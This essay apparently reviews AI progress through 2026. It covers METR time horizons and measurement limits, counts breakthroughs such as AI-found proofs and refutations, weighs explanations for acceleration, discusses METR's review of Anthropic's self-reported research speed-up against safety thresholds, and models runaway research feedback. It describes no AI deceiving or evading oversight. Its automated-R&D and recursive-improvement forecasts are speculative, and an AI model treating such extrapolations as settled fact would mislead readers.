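METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then had AI agents attempt them and fitted a curve relating an agent's success to the human time. In a simplified form, the curve is

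P = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, H is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is 50%. If b is 1 and H is four hours, the agent has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on an eight-hour task. A time horizon of 40 hours therefore does not mean that someone can hand an agent a week's work and expect to get it back finished. The agent fails half the time, and at b = 1 the longest task it completes 80% of the time takes a person ten hours.

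METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. The essay *METR Time Horizons* describes an early 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, which put the doubling time of recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR had noted a possible speed-up in its original study, but only six data points supported it.

The pace has changed little since then. Claude Opus 4.5 managed tasks of nearly five hours in November 2025, and a year later the best models managed about a working week, or 40 hours. That is an eightfold increase, or one doubling every four months, which is close to the increase of about 7.6-fold a year that Ho and colleagues' index had implied. However, both measures rely on self-contained tasks that researchers can score, so they share some weaknesses.

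Measuring the newest models is difficult because they succeed at nearly everything in the original set. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of those tasks had taken people eight hours or less. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, researchers have to extend the curve beyond their data to find where it would cross 50%. Suppose METR had only 20 eight-hour tasks and knew that b was 1:

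| Tasks solved out of 20 | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 16 | 32 hours |
| 17 | 45 hours |
| 18 | 72 hours |
| 19 | 152 hours |

One more success, which could easily be luck, adds 13 hours at the top of the table and 80 hours at the bottom. METR's very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 reflects this problem. Longer tasks help, but timing ten experts on a 40-hour task takes ten working weeks of labour. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update uses a new METR Capability Index, which gives each model a general score, as Epoch AI's index does.

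The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index with OpenAI's and Google's figures for internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated values were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October.

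His comparison is strong evidence that a model's time horizon is not the length of ordinary office task it can complete. Real work has unclear goals, missing information and standards that an automatic grader does not check. The comparison is weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because the extrapolated values are not METR's own measurements and employees may give models harder work as the models improve. That would make the success rate on delegated tasks rise more slowly than the models' ability.

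### Bounded and unbounded measures

The measures can also disagree because some have a limit and others do not. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, study this by comparing a developer whose training budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays constant. Both benefit from better chips and methods, so the effective compute of both grows, but at different rates. They call a measure P "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually disappears, whatever their growth rates b and a and their starting compute C₀:

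P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows, with b > a > 1

Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "mighty" if the gap lasts and "meek" if it doesn't. They prove that every measure with a maximum is meek. A measure without a maximum is usually mighty, unless it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Accuracy and reliability show how close the two kinds can be. Let L be the loss above its floor and T the number of tokens in an answer. If every token has to be right and errors are independent, accuracy is e^(−LT). When errors are rare, the error rate ε is approximately LT. Since L falls as A × C^(−α), it follows that

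log(1/ε) ≈ α × log(C) − log(AT)

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but log(1/ε), which counts the nines in a figure like 99.9%, increases without limit as compute grows. The research on agents' mistakes showed that it is unrealistic to assume errors are independent, but this difference between the two measures doesn't depend on that assumption.

The table below applies this to two hypothetical developers whose models both start with a 10% error rate per step. The large developer's effective compute grows 18-fold a year and the small developer's grows sixfold, as in the earlier example of tripled and frozen budgets. The value of α is 0.154.

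| Year | Accuracy, large | Accuracy, small | Steps at even odds, large | Steps at even odds, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 64 | 27 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 594 | 109 |

The same two models support different conclusions about progress depending on whether they are measured by task length or accuracy. On task length, the large developer improves about ninefold in each five-year period, and its lead grows from 37 steps to 485. On accuracy, it gains nine points in the first five years and one point in the next five, and its lead shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.5. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures would conclude that progress had almost stopped and that the extra money had been wasted.

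The appropriate measure depends on the work. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Once accuracy is near 100%, a better model helps that engineer little, but an engineer who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep noticing improvements.

Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4o scored 88.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, and that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The gains shrank from 2.3 points to 1.5. But if the most a model could score by answering correctly is 93.5%, the gap to that limit fell by almost a third each time, from 7.1 points to 4.8 and then 3.3. AI companies have since largely stopped reporting MMLU scores.

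Pretraining loss has a floor, so it should normally flatten as models improve, which makes its steeper fall at OpenAI more striking. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no maximum and rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The time horizon also has no maximum, and it grows exponentially when the index grows linearly.

Whether each dollar bought less progress in 2026 also depends on the scale. S&P Global puts spending at $404 billion for 2025 and $790 billion for 2026. At a rate of 14 index points a year, that is a cost of about $29 billion and then $56 billion a point, so the return per dollar fell by about half. But the time horizon grew by about 35 hours in the year to November 2026, from only five hours at the start, so the return per dollar measured in hours rose at least threefold. Neither calculation allows for the delay between spending and new models, and the index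 and the time horizon are equally arbitrary as measures of value to a customer.

### Where the measures disagree

The table gives the rates for each measure. The 2026 rates for Anthropic's loss, the index and the time horizon are rough calculations from individual models, not fitted trends.

| Measure | Earlier rate | 2026 rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell 0.022 a year | Fell 0.156 a year from February | Misses reinforcement learning; small test set containing only code |
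| Anthropic's pretraining loss | Fell about 0.018 a year to February 2025 | Fell at least about 0.02 a year, without unreleased models | Misses reinforcement learning; rate depends on the models chosen |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Rose 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, then 14 from September 2024 | Rose about 15 points a year to June | Arbitrary units; covers only what benchmarks test |
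| METR's time horizon | Doubled every 7 months, then about every 3.5 | Doubled about every 4 months | Too few long tasks; tasks are tidier than real work |

The measurements diverge most clearly in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a corresponding break. On 5 December, METR's researchers hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss does not measure. Until someone explains the difference, the most defensible reading is that general ability kept improving in 2026 at about the fast rate of 2025, and that a sharp improvement in OpenAI's pretraining had not yet changed that rate.

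## Whether breakthroughs became rarer in 2026

The measurements of ability can't settle Blyd's literal forecast, which was about breakthroughs. People use the word for a new method of building AI, for a model that does something no earlier model could do, and for a discovery that AI makes in another field. Each needs its own counting rule:

- **Methods.** A method counts if it gives developers a new way to turn compute into ability, outsiders know roughly how it works, and at least one competitor has adopted it.
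- **Capabilities.** A capability counts if someone had publicly named the milestone before any model reached it. Only the first model to reach it counts.
- **Discoveries.** A discovery counts if it settles an open problem famous beyond its own speciality, AI supplied an essential part of the solution, and a computer has checked the proof. Each problem counts once, however many companies solve it, and partial results don't count.

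| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | 1 | 0 | None confirmed, several candidates |
| New capabilities in mathematics | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Discoveries | 0 | 0 | At least 4 |

By these rules, Blyd was wrong about capabilities and discoveries. His forecast might still be right about methods under a more generous rule, but developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell.

### Methods for building AI

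The one clear case is the reasoning model. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024, and other leading developers soon built their own. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, with a paper on how to train it. Benaich (2026) notes in *The State of AI Report 2026* that R1 surpassed o1. R1 used the same basic approach as o1, so it does not count as a new breakthrough for 2025, although outsiders learned more about the approach from DeepSeek than from OpenAI.

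Several developments in 2026 may have been breakthroughs. The Information reported in *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers* that new ways of reasoning were spreading through the industry in September. It also reported that a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model had raised security concerns. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply, which may also point to a breakthrough, though more compute could explain part of the fall. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining, so at least some of the improvement probably came from better methods.

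OpenAI has not explained those insights. Pachocki wrote that even publishing the loss figures "took some consideration", as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, so the company is unlikely to describe the techniques behind them. Outsiders also had to guess how OpenAI had trained o1 until DeepSeek published its own training method four months later. If the same happens again, outsiders will not be able to count a method from late 2026 until 2027.

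Jerry Tworek had been one of OpenAI's strongest believers in reinforcement learning, but he did not think existing methods were enough. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reported in August that he thought reinforcement learning had not led to AGI. He was by then working on a new model architecture, which gave him a stake in that view, and he may not have known what OpenAI had developed after he left.

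The strict count of breakthroughs for 2025 is zero, so the count for 2026 cannot be lower. Someone who included R1 would count one for 2025, and could reasonably say in December 2026 that the forecast was holding.

### Milestones people had named in advance

A milestone fixed in advance prevents people from changing the standard afterwards. In September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained of a "neverending shell game" in which critics respond to each new ability by saying that nobody ever doubted it, and then name something else that would impress them (*The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, 2026). He recalls that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem would be a reason to panic. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each of these seven famous problems.

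In 2019, researchers proposed a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a goal for AI. Google DeepMind's system came one point short in 2024, and AI systems achieved gold-medal scores in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It was the first Millennium problem solved by AI.

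In 2022, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the other 2026 milestone as a "dream task" in which AI would take one of his papers, fill in the missing details of the proofs and verify them. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he did not imagine that AI would find the proofs itself within five years.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Most of the evidence on discoveries comes from the last three months of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from a model it had not released. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result used about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

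OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000, not counting the cost of training the model.

OpenAI provided Lean proofs for many of the results. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its software checks that every step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. It can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one the mathematician meant to prove, so people still have to compare the two.

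The manuscripts without Lean proofs were riskier. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day after release because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

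One of the 372 problems was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns colouring the points of a network in which each link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point, following the links, and trying another colour if two rules conflict. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. He proposed that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a network where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one where none obeys more than 1%. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem could be used to solve efficiently every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

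The conjecture matters because it implies that many standard approximation methods are the best possible. For example, an algorithm can split any network into two groups so that the number of links between them is at least about 88% of the maximum. The proof means that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

The proof has a Lean certificate, but people did not yet understand it when OpenAI released it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told him the paper was impossible to read without AI help. He also quotes her as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Her reaction is good evidence that the model had done more than combine familiar techniques.

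### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic problem with n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to determine whether any combination of values meets every condition. Trying all the combinations takes about 2^n steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a smaller factor, as

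2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

The multiplier of n in this exponent approaches zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any proposed c, but it falls extremely slowly. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the multiplier is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.46 for 10^100 variables. The result overturned a central assumption of the field but has little practical use. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that existing 3-SAT software uses. The algorithm also doesn't help with many other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

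OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a separate refutation of ETH. An internal Claude model found this refutation, which also has a Lean proof. Two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, wrote simpler versions within days. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that there was an even simpler refutation by late November. The ETH refutation quickly became simple enough for people to follow, unlike the Unique Games proof.

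### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below a number x, and the hypothesis implies that this estimate is never wrong by much more than √x, which is 100 million when x is 10^16. One of OpenAI's October results had already limited the error to roughly x^(7/8), or 100 trillion for the same x.

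On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine as noting that Alpöge had spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That suggestion is enough to count the proof as an AI discovery here, but the proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

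Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers certified it the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. These checks make an error very unlikely, but they don't explain why the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians may need years to extract the main ideas.

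### How the 2026 discoveries compare with those of 2025

The four discoveries in the count are the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Unique Games proof, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. All four have Lean proofs. A looser rule would add at least three more, including a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, which OpenAI settled in May. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the Erdős conjecture as the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. The counts of zero for 2024 and 2025 are based largely on Williams's judgement.

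In matrix multiplication, for example, AI made a much larger advance in 2026 than in 2025. Multiplying two n × n matrices, or tables of numbers, in the ordinary way takes about n^3 steps, and mathematicians have tried since the 1960s to find the lowest possible exponent. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made a modest improvement in a special case by finding a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Applying this method repeatedly to larger matrices lowers the exponent for that kind of method from 2.807 to 2.792, although other methods had already reached about 2.37 in theory. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI's model reached 2.25 in October 2026, and that OpenAI proved in November that this is the lowest possible exponent.

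Another 2025 announcement was wrong. In October, an OpenAI executive wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by Erdős. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, the model had found the solutions in existing papers that were missing from the website listing the problems as open. Counting these solutions as breakthroughs would have added ten to the 2025 total and made 2026 look less exceptional.

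### Objections to the count

All of these discoveries are in mathematics or theoretical computer science, where a computer can check an answer. Developers can therefore reward correct proofs automatically during training, and afterwards nobody has to read thousands of failed attempts. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Blyd made no exception for mathematics, so the forecast still fails, but Williams's point greatly limits what we can infer from the discoveries about other work. Legal arguments, for example, are much harder to check than proofs.

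Counts of breakthroughs also depend on publicity. OpenAI chose which problems to attempt and when to publish, and it attracted far more attention by releasing hundreds of results on one day. But publicity can also miss discoveries. In November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that open problems were being solved so fast that he could not post about each one.

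The seven Millennium problems avoid most of this difficulty because the list predates the models. Mathematicians solved one in the first 25 years, and AI helped to solve two in the autumn of 2026. After Navier–Stokes was solved, expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year. 虎嗅网 noted that the Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved after the Lean checks. A count based on the institute's list would therefore miss the proof, but only because of the institute's procedures.

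The most serious problem with the large numbers is that one model can produce many results at once. The October release gives very different totals depending on the unit:

| Unit | Number in the October release |
|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Problems | 372 |
| Problems that OpenAI considers fully solved | About 234 |
| Problems with a complete Lean proof by 10 October | About 156 |
| Problems on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important | 90 |
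| Results of the highest theoretical interest | At least 3 |
| Models | 1 |

A single improvement in the model may have put all 372 problems within reach, so they are not 372 separate pieces of evidence about the pace of AI progress. That explanation fits OpenAI's statement, reported by overfeed.news, that groundbreaking mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Rival companies also solve the same problems. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. The two proofs, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, should count as one discovery.

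Grouping the discoveries by company leaves two breakthroughs in 2026, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. That is far fewer than 722, but still more than in 2025. Grouping also means that the yearly total can swing sharply. A model that solves everything within its reach in one month leaves only harder problems, so discoveries could become rarer in 2027 even if the models keep improving.

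## Whether the 2026 acceleration will last

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen steeply since February 2026, and Anthropic's ability scores have risen faster since late 2025. How fast models improve in 2027 depends largely on what caused these changes. If the two companies were catching up after a slow period, their gains should shrink once they have caught up. But if AI is now speeding up AI research, the faster pace could continue or increase.

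### A backlog at OpenAI

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, the company solved the problem in early 2026 and could then use chips it already had for a quick series of larger training runs. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, described a model called Spud, from around March, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. About five or six months seem to have passed between Spud and the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That is long enough for a larger run, since outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months. gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving it out of their analysis of the loss data.

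A sudden recovery of this kind is plausible. Patel and Han point out that many things break as training runs get bigger. For example, memory runs out, or the signals that adjust the model's parameters become too large or too small to be useful. A developer that fixes such a fault can immediately use much more of the compute it already owns.

OpenAI's figures fit this explanation quite well. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 6% a year, which is the rate Kaplan's formula gives when compute grows 3.3-fold a year. By November, OpenAI had roughly returned to the path that steady growth would have produced. The match may be partly luck, because the formula doesn't account for improvements in methods and was fitted to different text.

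The timing within 2026 is harder to explain. GPT-5.5, released in April, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5 from 14 months earlier, as Don't Worry About the Vase notes, so most of the fall in loss came after April. By Kaplan's formula, going from that loss (0.876) to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 takes about 17 times the effective compute. OpenAI would have had to achieve that increase in about seven months, which implies either a very large reserve of unused chips or unusually fast research.

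If the backlog explanation is right and OpenAI keeps to a path of 6% a year, its released models should reach a loss of about 0.715 in November 2027. At the pace since February 2026, they would reach about 0.605. OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November 2026, more than halfway to 0.715, so its progress would have to slow soon to stay on the 6% path.

### Why ability scores showed no matching break

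In a METR note of 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and a colleague propose that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll describes the note as a hypothesis that has had less review than METR's usual reports. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas on a benchmark the model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. A model could therefore become much better at prediction without getting proportionally better at using a long chain of reasoning.

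The best ability score can rise at a nearly steady rate even when the sources of its gains change greatly. In a hypothetical case, better prediction adds 1 point in 2025 and 8 in 2026, while better use of long outputs adds 13 and then 7. The score rises by 14 points and then by 15, so the totals don't reveal the change. Gains from better use of long outputs can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same loss, to reinforcement learning.

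The example also shows why steady yearly gains in an index don't reliably predict its gain in 2027. If OpenAI's pretraining fell back to its old pace while long outputs kept adding 7 points, the yearly gain would drop from 15 points to 8. If pretraining kept its new pace and long outputs added 13 points again, the gain would rise to 21.

### Reinforcement learning at different dates

Anthropic's acceleration needs a separate explanation, because the company had no comparable stall in pretraining. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic is having a later version of the speed-up OpenAI had in 2024, when large-scale reinforcement learning began. According to Epoch AI, METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI was setting most of the records at that point, so its trend was the industry's trend until Anthropic caught up. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration,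 because they were not yet good enough, and nostalgebraist sees no need to credit them with a similar one at Anthropic.

Ord's point that reinforcement learning is cheap to scale only while it is a small part of the budget also limits how long such a speed-up can last. Take a developer whose total training compute triples every year:

| Year | Total training compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth over the year |
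|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| 2 | 300 | 10% | 30 | 30 times |
| 3 | 900 | 50% | 450 | 15 times |
| 4 | 2,700 | 50% | 1,350 | 3 times |

Once reinforcement learning takes half the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. The essay *METR Time Horizons* used this reasoning in early 2026 to forecast a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown did not come in 2026, when the length of tasks that AI could complete kept doubling about every four months. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of the budget is now so high that it may not be able to double again.

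This explanation accounts well for when the two accelerations began, but less well for how long they lasted. By nostalgebraist's own description, each company's scores followed a roughly straight line after the break, in OpenAI's case for about two years. A brief rise in the share of compute should have produced a short burst of faster gains and then a flatter line, unless developers also kept finding better ways to use reinforcement learning.

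### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

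According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR could study Anthropic's scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised them.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's estimates vary a great deal with the method:

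| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration is not real.

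The jump that dprkay saw when the Mythos models arrived could also explain part of the rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a jump alone cannot explain the rise, because the unreleased models continue the steeper line. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently.

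METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It judged that factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began could still be right. By October 2026, METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's employees disagreed with one another about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

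Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted evidence that it said could help other developers go faster. METR disclosed where the redactions mattered to its conclusions, but acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement more than they should. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's models improved faster on tasks with clear answers, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

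The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was less than twofold. Its private central estimate was just below two, as Brinsa reports, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

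### How much AI speeds up researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this is because effective compute depends on both computing power and methods, and only methods have accelerated. Before the acceleration, computing power grew 3.3-fold a year and methods improved sixfold, so effective compute grew about 20-fold. Doubling that pace means squaring the annual growth, to roughly 390-fold. If computing power still grows 3.3-fold, methods have to supply about 120-fold, which means improving 2.7 times as fast as before, measured in doublings.

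Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get about seven times as much done. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for the easiest ideas running out. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers instead of 2, the same calculation gives only about 2.8 times.

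Direct evidence about researchers' productivity is patchy. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considers this very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead uses Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, but others at METR disagree.

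OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

Under METR's formula for time horizons, with b set to 1, success rates of 23% and 46% on three-hour tasks correspond to time horizons of about 0.9 and 2.6 hours. That is one doubling every 4.6 months, close to the pace METR has measured, although 2.6 hours is still far below a working week. If staff gave the agents harder tasks as the models improved, the true pace was faster.

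Based on the same figures, the effect on speed appears modest. If all research consisted of such tasks and AI did its share instantly, with nothing to check afterwards, research would have gone 1.3 times as fast in March and 1.85 times as fast in October. For a 12-fold speed-up, AI would have to remove 92% of the time research takes. But AI also has benefits beyond saving time. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas.

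Part of this benefit may come only once, as researchers go from using little AI to using a lot. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. dprkay reads an earlier OpenAI chart as showing that use by the heaviest tenth of researchers doubled in five weeks, to at least $7,500 each a day. Another year at that rate would bring this to about $8 million a day. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its AI, but dprkay estimates that even at a tenth of list price, it could afford only a few more doublings. After that, gains would have to come from better or cheaper models.

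### Why feedback need not run away

Cotra expects AI to speed up researchers more and more as it improves and notes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

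Feedback does not have to lead to an explosion, though. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competing developers and writes the pace of progress as

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

- F is ability, from 0 for AI that automates machine-learning engineering to 1 for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.
- K is the developer's installed compute, and x is the share it uses for research on new abilities.
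- φ(F) is the productivity of research, which changes as models improve.
- ε is the research elasticity, which sets how strongly the pace responds to compute.

Gan assumes that ε is one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research productivity rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. As a result, progress accelerates sharply, with the first half taking about 15 months and the second about three. Gan took the 18-month total from an AI Futures Project scenario as an input to the model, so it is not a forecast.

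The results depend heavily on the assumed rise in productivity. The table keeps the equation and starting pace fixed but varies the assumptions. Only the 18-month result comes from Gan's own scenario.

| Productivity of research as F goes from 0 to 1 | Months to F = 1, compute doubling every six months | Months to F = 1, compute constant |
|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | 18 | 32 |
| Stays the same | 30 | 81 |
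| Halves | 35 | 117 |

Better models give researchers more help, which raises their productivity, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which lowers it. If the two effects cancel out, progress speeds up only when compute grows and holds steady when compute is constant. If the growing difficulty outweighs the extra help, a developer with constant compute slows down, even though each model is a better research assistant than the last.

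The elasticity of one half also weakens feedback that works through efficiency. Suppose a developer takes 12 months to halve the compute that each AI researcher needs. It can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but research goes only about 1.4 times as fast. What happens next depends on the difficulty of the next halving:

| Research needed for each halving, relative to the last | Time taken by successive halvings |
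|---|---|
| The same | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months |
| 1.4 times as much | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months |
| Twice as much | 12, 17, 24 and 34 months |

In the top row, the times shrink so quickly that any number of halvings would fit into about 41 months, which is the hyperbolic growth that Genewein and colleagues describe. In the bottom row, the feedback fades. Nobody has measured which row describes AI research. The elasticity of one half is also an assumption, and with an elasticity of one, growth in the middle row would be hyperbolic too.

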